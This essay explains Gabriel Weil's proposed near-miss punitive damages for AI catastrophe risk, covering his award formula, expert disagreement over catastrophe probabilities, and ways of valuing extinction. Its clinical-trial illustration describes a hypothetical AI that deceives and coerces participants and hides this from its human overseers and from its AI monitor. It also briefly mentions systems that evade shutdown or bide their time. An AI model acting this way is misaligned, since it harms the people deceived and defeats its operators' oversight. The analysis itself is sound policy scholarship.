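# Punitive Damages Scaled to AI Catastrophe Risk When the Probability Is Uncertain

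## The proposed award and the numbers it needs

Near-miss damages are a form of punitive damages for harm from artificial intelligence, proposed by the law professor Gabriel Weil in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They would apply when an AI system causes injuries that its developer can afford to compensate, but in a way that suggests it could have caused a catastrophe. A court would charge the developer for the injuries and for the expected harm of the catastrophe that did not happen, which is the probability of the catastrophe multiplied by the harm it would have done. The award's accuracy depends on estimates of the probability and the harm, and both are difficult to estimate.

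### How liability deters

The proposal belongs to tort law, which lets an injured person sue a private party for a civil wrong other than a breach of contract. It covers car accidents, medical malpractice and defective products. A plaintiff who wins normally collects compensatory damages for the harm actually suffered. In AXRP's interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil explained that, in theory, this payment should leave the plaintiff indifferent between being injured and compensated and never being injured at all. Punitive damages are added to compensatory damages, and Open Casebook's *Damages* defines their purpose as punishing the defendant. Economists of law add that they deter conduct that compensation alone would not.

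Whether a defendant has to pay anything depends on the liability rule. Under negligence, the plaintiff must prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the defendant pays even after taking every reasonable precaution. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It? You Buy It* (2024), illustrates negligence with a driver who hits someone with an SUV. The court asks whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed so large a car or whether the trip was worth the danger to other people. Strict liability applies to blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger, because these activities are uncommon and remain very dangerous even when done carefully. Weil wants courts to treat training and deploying advanced AI systems the same way.

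In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ketan Ramakrishnan (2026) disputes this view of negligence, arguing that a court can find it negligent to release a dangerous model at all, however careful the developer was. He cites a 1951 English case about a ball that was hit out of a cricket ground and struck a passer-by, in which Lord Reid wrote that people should not play cricket on a ground if they cannot do so without substantial risk.

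A company that builds an AI system collects the profits, while much of the danger falls on strangers who never bought the product, a problem economists call an externality. Both rules deter by making the company expect to pay for whatever harm it does, which gives it a reason to weigh the danger as if it were its own. This works well for a driver with insurance, but it stops working when the harm exceeds what the defendant could ever pay.

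### Harm too large to pay for

A defendant is judgment-proof if it lacks the assets to compensate its victims in full, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that such a defendant takes too little care. Insurance increases the amount a defendant can pay, but only up to a limit. Weil told AXRP that policies tend to top out around $10 billion, and the 2025 paper treats roughly $20 billion as an amount that insurers could feasibly cover all or most of.

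In an example from Ramakrishnan, a developer has assets of $5 billion and a model that might cause $200 billion of damage. The developer can choose among three safety regimes, which differ in cost and in how much they reduce the risk. Under strict liability it must pay for any disaster, but it can't lose more than its $5 billion. The last two columns below add the cost of each regime to the expected loss, first for the developer and then for society as a whole.

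| Safety regime | Cost | Chance of disaster | Developer's expected cost | Society's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

The developer does best with the basic regime, even though society would do best, by a wide margin, with the comprehensive one. This is because the developer counts only $5 billion of a $200 billion disaster.

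Ramakrishnan argues from this for a negligence rule. A developer that can escape liability by proving it took reasonable care has a reason to buy the better regimes, to the extent that it expects the court to judge care by how much a regime reduces risk. Weil would keep strict liability and make the developer pay for the missing $195 billion in another way. His method also has to cover worse cases in which nobody could sue afterward, such as human extinction or a catastrophe that leaves no functioning courts.

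### The formula

No court can collect damages after an uninsurable catastrophe, so Weil would have courts collect for the *risk* of one when a developer is on trial for a smaller, related harm. He describes this as pulling the liability forward. He acknowledges one precursor, a blog post by Robin Hanson on "foom liability", which proposed a fixed rule for punitive damages. The award would increase with the number of items a case met on a checklist of ways AI could kill everyone. Weil told AXRP that he found Hanson's rule fairly arbitrary and preferred to aim directly at the quantity that matters, even if a jury would struggle to estimate it.

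His own formula appeared in February 2024, in Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. It gives the punitive damages due to a single plaintiff:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

- S is the plaintiff's punitive award.
- N is the expected uninsurable harm from the developer's conduct.
- CP is the plaintiff's compensatory damages.
- CT is the total expected compensable harm from the same conduct, to all its victims.
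- EP is the elasticity of the uninsurable risk with respect to this plaintiff's injury.
- EA is the average of that elasticity across all the compensable harms.

The award depends mainly on N, the expected uninsurable harm. Harm is uninsurable if it is too large for any defendant or insurer to pay for, or if no court would be left to order payment. For a single possible catastrophe, N is p times M, where p is the probability that the conduct would cause it and M is the dollar value of the damage. For several, N is the sum of those products. In the interview, Weil imagined a system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of causing human extinction. Counted in lives, the first risk comes to 100 expected deaths. The second comes to 8,000, given a population of eight billion, so it adds 80 times as much to N even though it is 100 times less likely.

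Weil has the court judge p as of training or deployment, so N is what a reasonable person would have estimated then, with the information the developer had or should have had. The probability at the time of trial is irrelevant to what the developer risked, because by then the developer has probably withdrawn the system and the chance that it will still cause a catastrophe has dropped close to zero.

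The fraction CP/CT divides N among the victims, so someone who suffered 1 percent of the compensable harm receives 1 percent of N before the last term adjusts that amount.

That last term, the elasticity, measures how closely an injury is connected with the larger danger. It is the percentage by which a precaution would have reduced the risk of catastrophe, divided by the percentage by which it would have reduced the plaintiff's expected harm. In Weil's example, the precaution cuts the plaintiff's expected harm in half. If it also halves the uninsurable risk, the elasticity is 50/50, or 1. If it lowers the uninsurable risk by only 10 percent, the elasticity is 10/50, or 0.2. A system that injured a patient because it misread a dosage table might need only a clearer table, which would leave the chance of catastrophe about the same. But if the system injured the patient while deceiving its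 supervisors, the fix would have to stop the deception, and that would plausibly lower both the patient's expected harm and the risk of catastrophe.

### The clinical trial

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) applies the idea to an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky new drug. The system has trouble finding participants honestly, and it deceives and coerces people into joining instead of reporting the difficulty. It hides this from the humans in charge and deceives the less capable but more trusted AI system that monitors it. The drug makes the participants very ill, and they sue.

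The system clearly was not doing what its deployers wanted, but it revealed this over something fairly small, perhaps because it had narrow goals or a short time horizon. A system with broader goals could have behaved well until it had an opportunity to do far more damage, and the deployers could not have been confident beforehand which kind they had.

Weil supposes that 100 participants each suffered $100,000 of harm, so that compensatory damages come to $10 million. He also supposes that the fact finder, usually a jury, puts the chance that this deployment would cause an uninsurable catastrophe at 0.2 percent, and the average harm from such a catastrophe at $1 trillion. Then

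N = 0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion.

Each plaintiff suffered one hundredth of the harm. All the injuries have the same connection with the catastrophe, so the elasticity ratio is 1. Under the formula, each plaintiff receives $2 billion × 1/100 × 1, or $20 million, in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

Suppose instead that fifty of the injuries had an elasticity of 1 and fifty had an elasticity of 0.2, for an average of 0.6. The first fifty plaintiffs would receive about $33.3 million each and the other fifty about $6.7 million each, and the developer would still pay $2 billion. If all hundred had an elasticity of 0.2, the ratio would return to 1 and the developer would again pay $2 billion. The elasticity terms therefore determine how the plaintiffs divide the money but don't affect the total. Weil seems to want them to do more than this. In a reply to a reader of his *Tort Law Can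 Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024), he wrote that punitive damages would be available only to the extent that the cheapest precautions against the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk. His published formula does not impose that condition.

CT is ambiguous in a second way, which affects the award more. Weil defines CT as the *expected* compensable harm, but he then says that estimating it means adding up the harm the system actually did. Suppose that when the developer deployed the clinical-trial system, there was only a one in ten chance of any such injuries. The expected compensable harm was then $1 million, and dividing by that figure would produce a total award of $20 billion. Dividing by the actual $10 million produces $2 billion. The developer would have to pay that only one time in ten, so its expected payment at deployment was $200 million. Only the $20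 billion award makes the developer expect to pay the full $2 billion of risk it created. Weil's worked example uses the simpler reading, dividing by actual harm, so the award for a near miss equals N.

The rarity of near misses limits the scheme in any case. To charge developers the full expected cost of catastrophe, courts have to spread it over the near misses that reach them, and each share must be small enough to pay. Weil calculates that with 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages could cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable amount. With only ten, they could cover ten times that amount. If insurance stops at $10 billion, the limits are $10 trillion and $100 billion, and the lower one is less than the damage in Ramakrishnan's example. Weil also concedes that developers might work hard to eliminate small, embarrassing incidents while doing little about the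 large risk. Under the formula, reducing the small harms lowers punitive damages only if it eliminates them, because then there is no plaintiff to sue.

### Where the proposal stands

Courts do not currently award damages of this kind. They can generally award punitive damages only against a defendant who acted with malice or recklessness, which Weil thinks plaintiffs could seldom prove in AI cases. Judges are also wary of awards that are a large multiple of the compensatory damages (in the clinical trial the multiple is 200). *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* concedes that there is no precedent for calculating punitive damages from a harm that never happened, and says legislatures are more likely than courts to allow them.

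No court has adopted the proposal. Weil was still arguing for it in February 2026, in a talk at Harvard Law School titled *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. His original paper, now called *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, is due out in the *Oregon Law Review* in 2027. Courts have only begun to handle the first large batch of tort suits over general-purpose AI models, many of them about chatbots and suicide. Plaintiffs keep filing more. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) reviewed eight complaints by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs.

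### Known risks and unknown ones

If a legislature adopted the formula, someone would have to determine N. Weil suggests that specialists test the AI system against particular routes to catastrophe. For each route, one set of tests would estimate the probability that the system is capable of following it, and another would estimate the probability that a capable system would do so. Multiplying these two probabilities by the harm gives the expected harm from that route. The sum across routes is a lower bound on N, because the testers will have missed some routes. Weil accepts that there may be no single correct value. He expects experts for each side to testify, and the jury to choose a figure within the range that a reasonable person could have reached.

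He adds, fairly, that any policy for reducing AI risk has this difficulty, because it assumes some estimate of how large the risk is. The main alternative in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) is a government scheme that would cover such disasters and charge developers premiums in proportion to the danger, and setting those premiums would also require an estimate of p.

How hard it is to supply p depends on the kind of ignorance involved. A commuter who has caught the same bus 500 times, and waited for a late one 50 times, can put the chance of a late bus at about 10 percent. She faces a known risk, because she knows the odds even though she can't say whether tomorrow's bus will be late. A traveller waiting for the first bus on a new line in a foreign city has no record to check when one passer-by tells him the buses are always on time and another says they never are. He faces deep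 uncertainty, also called Knightian uncertainty or ambiguity, in which the evidence does not single out one probability. He can still name a number, but someone equally sensible could name a very different one.

A jury in a near-miss case would be in a position much more like the traveller's, because no one has a record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency. Weil simply assumed the 0.2 percent in the clinical trial example. In a real lawsuit, the developer's expert would offer one figure and the plaintiffs' expert another, and since N is proportional to p, the award would vary by the same factor as their estimates. What should a court do when experts disagree about p by a factor of a hundred or more?

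## How far the award moves when the probability moves

The total award in the clinical trial case is proportional to both the probability p and the dollar value M of the catastrophe. If the right probability is 0.02 percent and the jury settles on 0.2 percent, the developer pays $2 billion for a risk worth $200 million. Overvaluing the catastrophe tenfold would have the same effect.

A court that is unsure of both numbers can make two errors, which may compound or cancel out. Logarithms make the combined effect easy to calculate, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

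log(award) = log p + log M

If the two errors are independent, the variance of the left side is the sum of the variances on the right. (Variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures the typical size of an error.) Suppose the typical error in each number is a factor of 10, or 1 on a base-10 logarithmic scale. The typical error in the award is then √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41 on that scale, a factor of about 26. For a central figure of $2 billion, the range is roughly $77 million to $52 billion. The factor is less than 100 because a court would rarely be wrong by a full factor of 10 in the same direction on both numbers.

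Most of the uncertainty in the award comes from whichever of p and M is less certain. If p is uncertain by a factor of 100 and M by a factor of 10, the award is uncertain by a factor of about 170. If a court learned M exactly, that factor would only fall to 100.

The errors in p and M may not be independent, because both numbers depend on what counts as a catastrophe. An expert who counts only human extinction will give a low p and an enormous M, while one who counts any disaster too big to insure will give a higher p and a lower average M. These differences partly offset each other if both numbers come from the same witness. A jury that takes p from one witness and M from another could multiply the probability of a moderate disaster by the cost of extinction. M is itself open to dispute, but the calculations below keep it at the $1 trillion that Weil assumed.

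### What experts have estimated

The published evidence on p consists mostly of opinions. The estimates depend heavily on what people assume about AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results of a survey that ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, as part of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel includes AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with strong records in forecasting competitions. They estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert answered as follows:

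| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

Forecasters on both sides reasoned that faster progress would leave governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

The threshold for a catastrophe matters even more. The same median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used a threshold of more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilization. They surveyed 272 experts in several rounds in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk.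 For 18 of those risks, the experts' average probability of a catastrophe within five years was at least 10 percent, assuming no new safeguards. Saeri and colleagues caution that these averages describe expert beliefs, not calibrated frequencies.

None of these thresholds matches Weil's category of uninsurable harm, which begins around $10 billion or $20 billion. The deaths of a tenth of humanity would be far above that line, so a survey about them leaves out most uninsurable disasters. An accident that killed 50 people would usually be well below that line.

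### How far individuals disagree

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a fall 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. Of those researchers, 1,321 estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5 percent, but the middle 90 percent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 percent. The mean was 16.2 percent, so a court that relied on this survey could triple the award by choosing the mean instead of the median.

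The wording of the question also affects the answers. Another 661 researchers in the survey were asked a narrower question, about humans losing control of advanced AI systems and suffering the same outcome, and their median answer was 10 percent. Losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances overall. Grace and colleagues also describe an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the question was worded. Their estimates were much lower when the question included the odds of other unlikely events for comparison. AI researchers are used to numbers and may be less suggestible, but Grace and colleagues don't rule out a similar effect.

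In a lawsuit, the jury would hear from individual experts, whose views can be much further apart than the medians of two groups. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientists Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99 percent, and Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) collects figures that researchers gave publicly that year. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50 percent, apparently without giving a time frame.

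The parties could also choose their experts from communities that already lean one way. In the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, from February 2026, 59 people due to attend a meeting on existential risk gave a median estimate of 25 percent for the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent. People who think the risk is negligible seldom go to such meetings, so a plaintiff's lawyer would have more reason than a developer's lawyer to look for a witness there.

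### Whether argument narrows the gap

Cross-examination might be expected to bring the experts closer together, but two earlier projects suggest that it would not. Hadshar describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 169 people made forecasts, debated them in teams and could revise them. These were the median estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, which the tournament defined as a population below 5,000:

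| Extinction by | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views, even though the participants had four months of discussion and incentives to share their best arguments.

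In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people it had picked because they disagreed. Eleven sceptics, most of them superforecasters, began with a median estimate of 0.10 percent for the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and eleven concerned experts began with 25 percent. They spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking by video, and each group learned to summarize the other's arguments well. At the end the medians were 0.12 and 20 percent, so the ratio between them had fallen from 250 to about 170.

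Much of the disagreement was about what counts as evidence. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might reduce their disagreement. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI systems had dangerous abilities such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. The project's organizers expected the answer to close only about 5 percent of the gap between the groups.

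People who are new to the subject of AI risk change their estimates of it more easily. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a poll of 89 people at a Harvard event where Soares presented his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and answered objections. In about an hour, the median estimate rose from the 40–60 percent band to the 60–80 percent band. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs. The audience had chosen to attend and was already worried, so the size of its estimates is a poor guide to the public's. The change in them is more relevant to a trial, because most jurors would also be newcomers.

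A court also cannot settle the matter by asking which forecasters have been right before. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions in the 2022 tournament that had been resolved by then. Experts in the relevant fields and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, and people's accuracy had practically no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance, and experts 8.6 percent, that an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and one did that year. This might be a reason to give the experts' higher risk estimates somewhat more weight, but predicting what AI can do is a different task from predicting whether it will kill people.

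### Agreement among AI models

AI systems' estimates vary much less than the researchers'. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, the same question that the 1,321 researchers had answered. The median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of estimates lay between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. The standard deviation was 4.6 percentage points, compared with 23 for the researchers.

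If the models' errors were independent, averaging 241 answers would leave a typical error of only about 0.3 points. But averaging doesn't remove an error the models share. If half the variance in each model's error came from a shared source, averaging 241 models would be about as accurate as averaging two with independent errors.

Kauk gives good reasons to think the models share errors. They may have learned from training data that included the survey question and published answers to it, and 18 percent of their explanations referred to sources such as surveys, experts or forecasters. Developers' efforts to shape the models' behaviour may also have made their answers more alike. Newer models agree more closely than older ones, which could reflect better knowledge of what AI can do, but could also come from more shared data or similar training methods. More expensive models, which tend to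 be more capable, gave higher estimates, with the typical estimate rising from 7 percent at the low end of the price range to 13.2 percent at the high end. But price is an imperfect measure of capability, and this pattern doesn't show that the higher figure is closer to the truth.

### From all of AI to one deployment

All these estimates are about AI as a whole, mostly over decades. A court in a near-miss case needs the risk that a particular developer created by training or deploying a particular system, and the surveys don't provide a way to derive that figure from their estimates.

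Suppose a court accepted the LEAP experts' 5 percent probability of a catastrophe by 2050 under rapid progress, and divided it equally among all comparable deployments up to then. With ten deployments, each would account for about 0.5 percent, and the award would be $5 billion if the catastrophe were valued at $1 trillion. With 1,000 deployments, each share would be about 0.005 percent and the award $50 million. The number of comparable deployments is therefore another uncertain input, and there is no agreed way to count them. Equal shares would also be wrong, because a system that can deceive its supervisors is presumably more dangerous than one that can't, though this doesn't establish how much more dangerous it is.

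Some of the risk can't be attributed to any single deployment. In the study by Saeri and colleagues, experts estimated a 16.6 percent chance that competition among AI developers and states would cause catastrophic harm within five years. A developer may contribute to that competition, but a court hearing a lawsuit over one clinical trial could hardly hold it responsible for all of that risk.

The relative disagreement in the 2022 tournament was also greatest over short periods. The two groups differed by a factor of 8 on extinction by 2100 and by a factor of 200 on extinction by 2030. This is a problem because much of the danger from one system would come in the few years before its replacement. Weil's proposed tests of specific routes to catastrophe would at least examine the system on trial, but experts would still have to decide how likely each route was.

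### The test case

A test case makes it easier to compare the ways a court could respond to this disagreement. It uses the facts of Weil's clinical trial, with 100 injured participants, $10 million in compensatory damages and a catastrophe valued at $1 trillion. Instead of a single probability, the court has estimates from five equally credible experts. The middle estimate is Weil's own, and the other four are hypothetical.

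| Estimate of p | Total punitive award | Award per plaintiff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002% | $20 million | $200,000 |
| 0.02% | $200 million | $2 million |
| 0.2% | $2 billion | $20 million |
| 1% | $10 billion | $100 million |
| 5% | $50 billion | $500 million |

The highest award is 2,500 times the lowest, even though the system, the deception and the injuries are the same in every row. The developer would owe only twice the compensatory damages at the top of the table, but might need to sell itself to pay the award at the bottom.

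One obvious response is to average the five estimates, but the award depends on the kind of average. The median estimate gives an award of $2 billion. The geometric mean, which is the fifth root of the product of the five estimates, gives about $1.3 billion. The ordinary mean gives about $12.4 billion, four fifths of which comes from the highest estimate.

The ordinary mean is correct if exactly one of the experts is right and each is equally likely to be that one. The probability of catastrophe is then one fifth of 0.002 percent, plus one fifth of 0.02 percent, and so on, which comes to 1.24 percent. The mean suits the award because N is itself an expected cost, and even a small chance that the risk is very high adds a lot to it. But the award then depends on how much credence the court gives to the most worried witness, whose testimony adds $10 billion if the chance that it is right is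 one in five, but only $1 billion if the chance is one in fifty.

To find the geometric mean, the court averages the logarithms of the five experts' estimates and converts the result back to a probability. This makes sense if the experts are all trying to measure the same quantity and each is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, because those errors then tend to cancel out. The method fails if any expert answers zero, because the mean and the award are then zero too. This could easily happen, since some researchers in the 2023 survey did answer zero.

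Using the median assumes only that experts are as likely to err upward as downward, and the size of the extreme estimates doesn't affect it. Some evidence supports this choice. On the resolved questions from the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the median forecast was more accurate than individual forecasters by roughly one standard deviation. But those questions were about events over a few years, and the result may not apply to the chance of something that has never happened.

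Small changes in the testimony affect the three averages very differently. With an even number of experts, the median below is the midpoint of the two middle estimates.

| Change in the testimony | Median | Geometric mean | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2 billion | $1.3 billion | $12.4 billion |
| The highest estimate is 10% instead of 5% | $2 billion | $1.5 billion | $22.4 billion |
| The lowest estimate is zero | $2 billion | $0 | $12.4 billion |
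| The expert with the highest estimate withdraws | $1.1 billion | $0.5 billion | $3.1 billion |
| A sixth expert also says 5% | $6 billion | $2.4 billion | $18.7 billion |

The median looks stable in the second and third rows, but adding one expert triples it. In a real case the parties would choose which experts to call, so they would have some control over every number in the table.

### How likely the near miss was

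The award also depends on whether a court reads CT, the total compensable harm, as the harm that occurred or as the expected harm. The figures above use the harm that occurred. To use the expected harm, a court would also need to know how likely the injuries were when the developer deployed the system.

Call that chance q, and suppose for simplicity that these injuries were the only compensable harm that could have happened. CT is then q × $10 million. The plaintiffs' compensatory damages still add up to $10 million, so their shares add up to 1/q, and the total award becomes

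N / q = M × (p / q)

At a 10 percent chance, every award in the test case is ten times larger, and the highest reaches $500 billion. At a 1 percent chance, the middle award would be $200 billion. An error in q also changes the award by the same factor, but in the opposite direction. If p, M and q are each uncertain by a factor of 10 and their errors are independent, the award is uncertain by a factor of about 54, compared with 26 when only p and M are uncertain.

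However, the errors in p and q might well be related. An expert who thinks the system was very prone to deception would probably assign high probabilities to both the injuries and the catastrophe. Suppose the least worried expert puts p at 0.002 percent and q at 1 percent, while the most worried puts p at 5 percent and q at 50 percent. Their awards would be $2 billion and $100 billion, which differ by a factor of 50 instead of 2,500.

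The award depends on the ratio of catastrophes to near misses. Experts may find it easier to agree that a catastrophe is one fiftieth as likely as a particular kind of near miss than to agree on the probability of either. How much they can infer about the larger danger from a near miss is a separate and difficult question.

An award based on expected harm charges the developer for the whole risk only if the estimate of q is right. If the court puts the chance of the injuries at 1 percent when it was really 10 percent, the middle award is $200 billion. A developer that foresaw this mistake, and could pay, would expect to lose $20 billion over a risk worth $2 billion.

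## What dollar figure to put on extinction or collapse

*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* proposes that a developer that created a one in a million chance of human extinction would owe a millionth of the value of extinction, but Weil gives no dollar figure for that value. The $1 trillion in his clinical trial example is an average over uninsurable catastrophes of every size. He told AXRP that his original paper also used $1 trillion as the point at which harm becomes uninsurable. With that threshold, the average can't be below $1 trillion, and any chance of greater harm would raise it.

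### The price of a small risk

Most attempts at a figure start from the value of a statistical life (VSL), the amount people pay to remove small risks of death, scaled up to one expected death. If 1,000 people would each pay $10,000 to remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists estimate the VSL from real choices, such as the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, reports that American agencies routinely use values of $10 million or more. For the whole world,

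M = VSL × population = $10 million × 8 billion = $80 quadrillion.

If extinction is valued at $80 quadrillion ($80,000 trillion), a one in a million risk of it has an expected cost of $80 billion, or $10 for each person alive.

Nobody could pay $80 quadrillion, and even the $10 million value of a statistical life (VSL) is nearly 120 times annual GDP per person in the United States. But the VSL is a price for small changes in risk, and *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2020) points out that it doesn't show what anyone would pay to avoid certain death. A court can still use it, because the award requires only the price of a small risk to each of many people.

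How small the risk has to be depends on how people trade money against survival. For people who are fairly averse to risk, Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, measures well-being in a year as

u(c) = 7 − 1/c

where c is consumption, with the American average set at 1, and death counts as zero. An average American's well-being is therefore 6. Someone facing a probability d of death would give up at most a share w of consumption, permanently, to remove it:

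7 − 1/(1 − w) = 6(1 − d), so w = 6d/(1 + 6d).

Scaling by the VSL amounts to using 6d instead. The same function gives the smallest permanent raise, x, that would make up for bearing the risk, from (1 − d)(7 − 1/(1 + x)) = 6. As shares of yearly consumption, the three amounts are:

| Risk of death | VSL scaling | Most a person would pay | Least a person would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
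| 1% | 6% | 5.7% | 6.5% |
| 5% | 30% | 23% | 46% |
| 10% | 60% | 38% | 200% |
| 50% | 300% | 75% | No amount is enough |

Well-being in this model never reaches 7, however much a person consumes, so no raise can make up for a risk greater than 1 in 7. At 0.2 percent, the middle estimate in the test case, the amount given by VSL scaling is almost the same as what people would pay and what they would accept. Parson (2007) similarly notes in *The Big One* that standard models give a constant value of life for risks below about 1 in 1,000. Even at 5 percent, the test case's highest estimate, VSL scaling gives about 30 percent more than people would pay and 35 percent less than they would accept, which is a small error compared with the experts' disagreement about p.

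A bigger problem is that $10 million is an American figure. Average income worldwide is roughly a sixth of the American average. If the VSL is proportional to income, the world average is about $1.7 million, and extinction costs about $13 quadrillion instead of $80 quadrillion. The lower figure is closer to what people would pay. At $10 million a life, removing a 0.2 percent risk would be worth $20,000 to each person, which is more than the average person in the world earns in a year. But a court that used the lower figure would charge a developer less for endangering a Bangladeshi than for endangering an American, and many people would find that unacceptable.

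Weil told AXRP that tort awards for deaths tend to be lower than the agencies' figures, because they don't count what a life was worth to the person who lost it. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article on whether a court could stop a particle accelerator that some people feared would destroy the Earth, applies this rule to the death of everyone. Under American law a dead person's estate generally can't recover damages for the death itself, although relatives may recover for their own losses. If everyone died instantly, no relatives would remain, and the damages would be zero. Weil considers the rule a quirk that needs fixing, and a legislature that adopted near-miss awards would have to replace it with another measure.

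### Posner's $600 trillion

Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge and a leading figure in the economics of law, arrived at a much lower price in his book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). He was considering an accident at a particle accelerator that would destroy the planet, and he put its probability at 1 in 10 million per year. His calculation was

$50,000 × 6 billion people × 2 = $600 trillion.

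The doubling was a rough allowance for future lives. The $50,000 was a hundredth of the $5 million that studies of dangerous jobs suggested at the time. Posner made this cut for any risk of death below one in a million, on the theory that people care disproportionately little about very small risks. He called the result very conservative and used it to show that the accelerator's costs appeared to exceed its benefits even when lives were valued this low. The expected cost of the accident over ten years was about $500 million, which turned a $400 million net benefit into a $100 million loss.

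Parson finds the hundredfold cut unpersuasive. People ignore many tiny risks but tend to overestimate ones that are unfamiliar, uncontrollable or dreaded, and an AI catastrophe would probably be all three. Market evidence can't settle the question either, because removing a risk that small would be worth only a few dollars to any one person.

The cut also produces strange comparisons. An asteroid two kilometres wide might kill 1.5 billion people, and the chance of one hitting in a given year is about 1 in 250,000. Because that probability is above Posner's threshold, he valued each life at $2 million and the disaster at $3 quadrillion, five times his price for the death of everyone. Reason reports that he also priced a biological attack that killed 100 million Americans at $1 quadrillion, counting $7 million per life plus $300 trillion for pain and suffering. *The Black Hole Case* objects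 that a death is equally bad however unlikely it was. At the full $5 million per life, the article values the same six billion people at $30 quadrillion, not counting future people.

Posner's method would not support a developer's lawyer who cited $600 trillion in the test case. The cut behind that figure applies only below a threshold probability, and even the lowest estimate of p, 0.002 percent, is 20 times that threshold. Without the cut, his $2 million per life, doubled for future lives and multiplied by today's population, comes to $32 quadrillion.

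### What society would pay

Economists who study catastrophes often ask what share of consumption a society would give up to avoid one. Martin and Pindyck estimate that preventing major pandemics would be worth more than 10 percent of consumption every year. Growiec and Prettner, in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), find that avoiding the existential risk from AI would be worth at least 10 percent a year, even if its probability is at the bottom of the range of expert opinion.

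Jones asks instead how much to spend on reducing AI risk. At $10 million per life, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's GDP per person. His main example assumes a 1 percent risk of extinction after ten years. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP each year. He also ran 10 million simulations with other assumptions, and the best amount averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. In a third of them it was zero, because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. For comparison, the United States lost nearly 4 percent of GDP in limiting Covid-19, which killed about 0.3 percent of its people.

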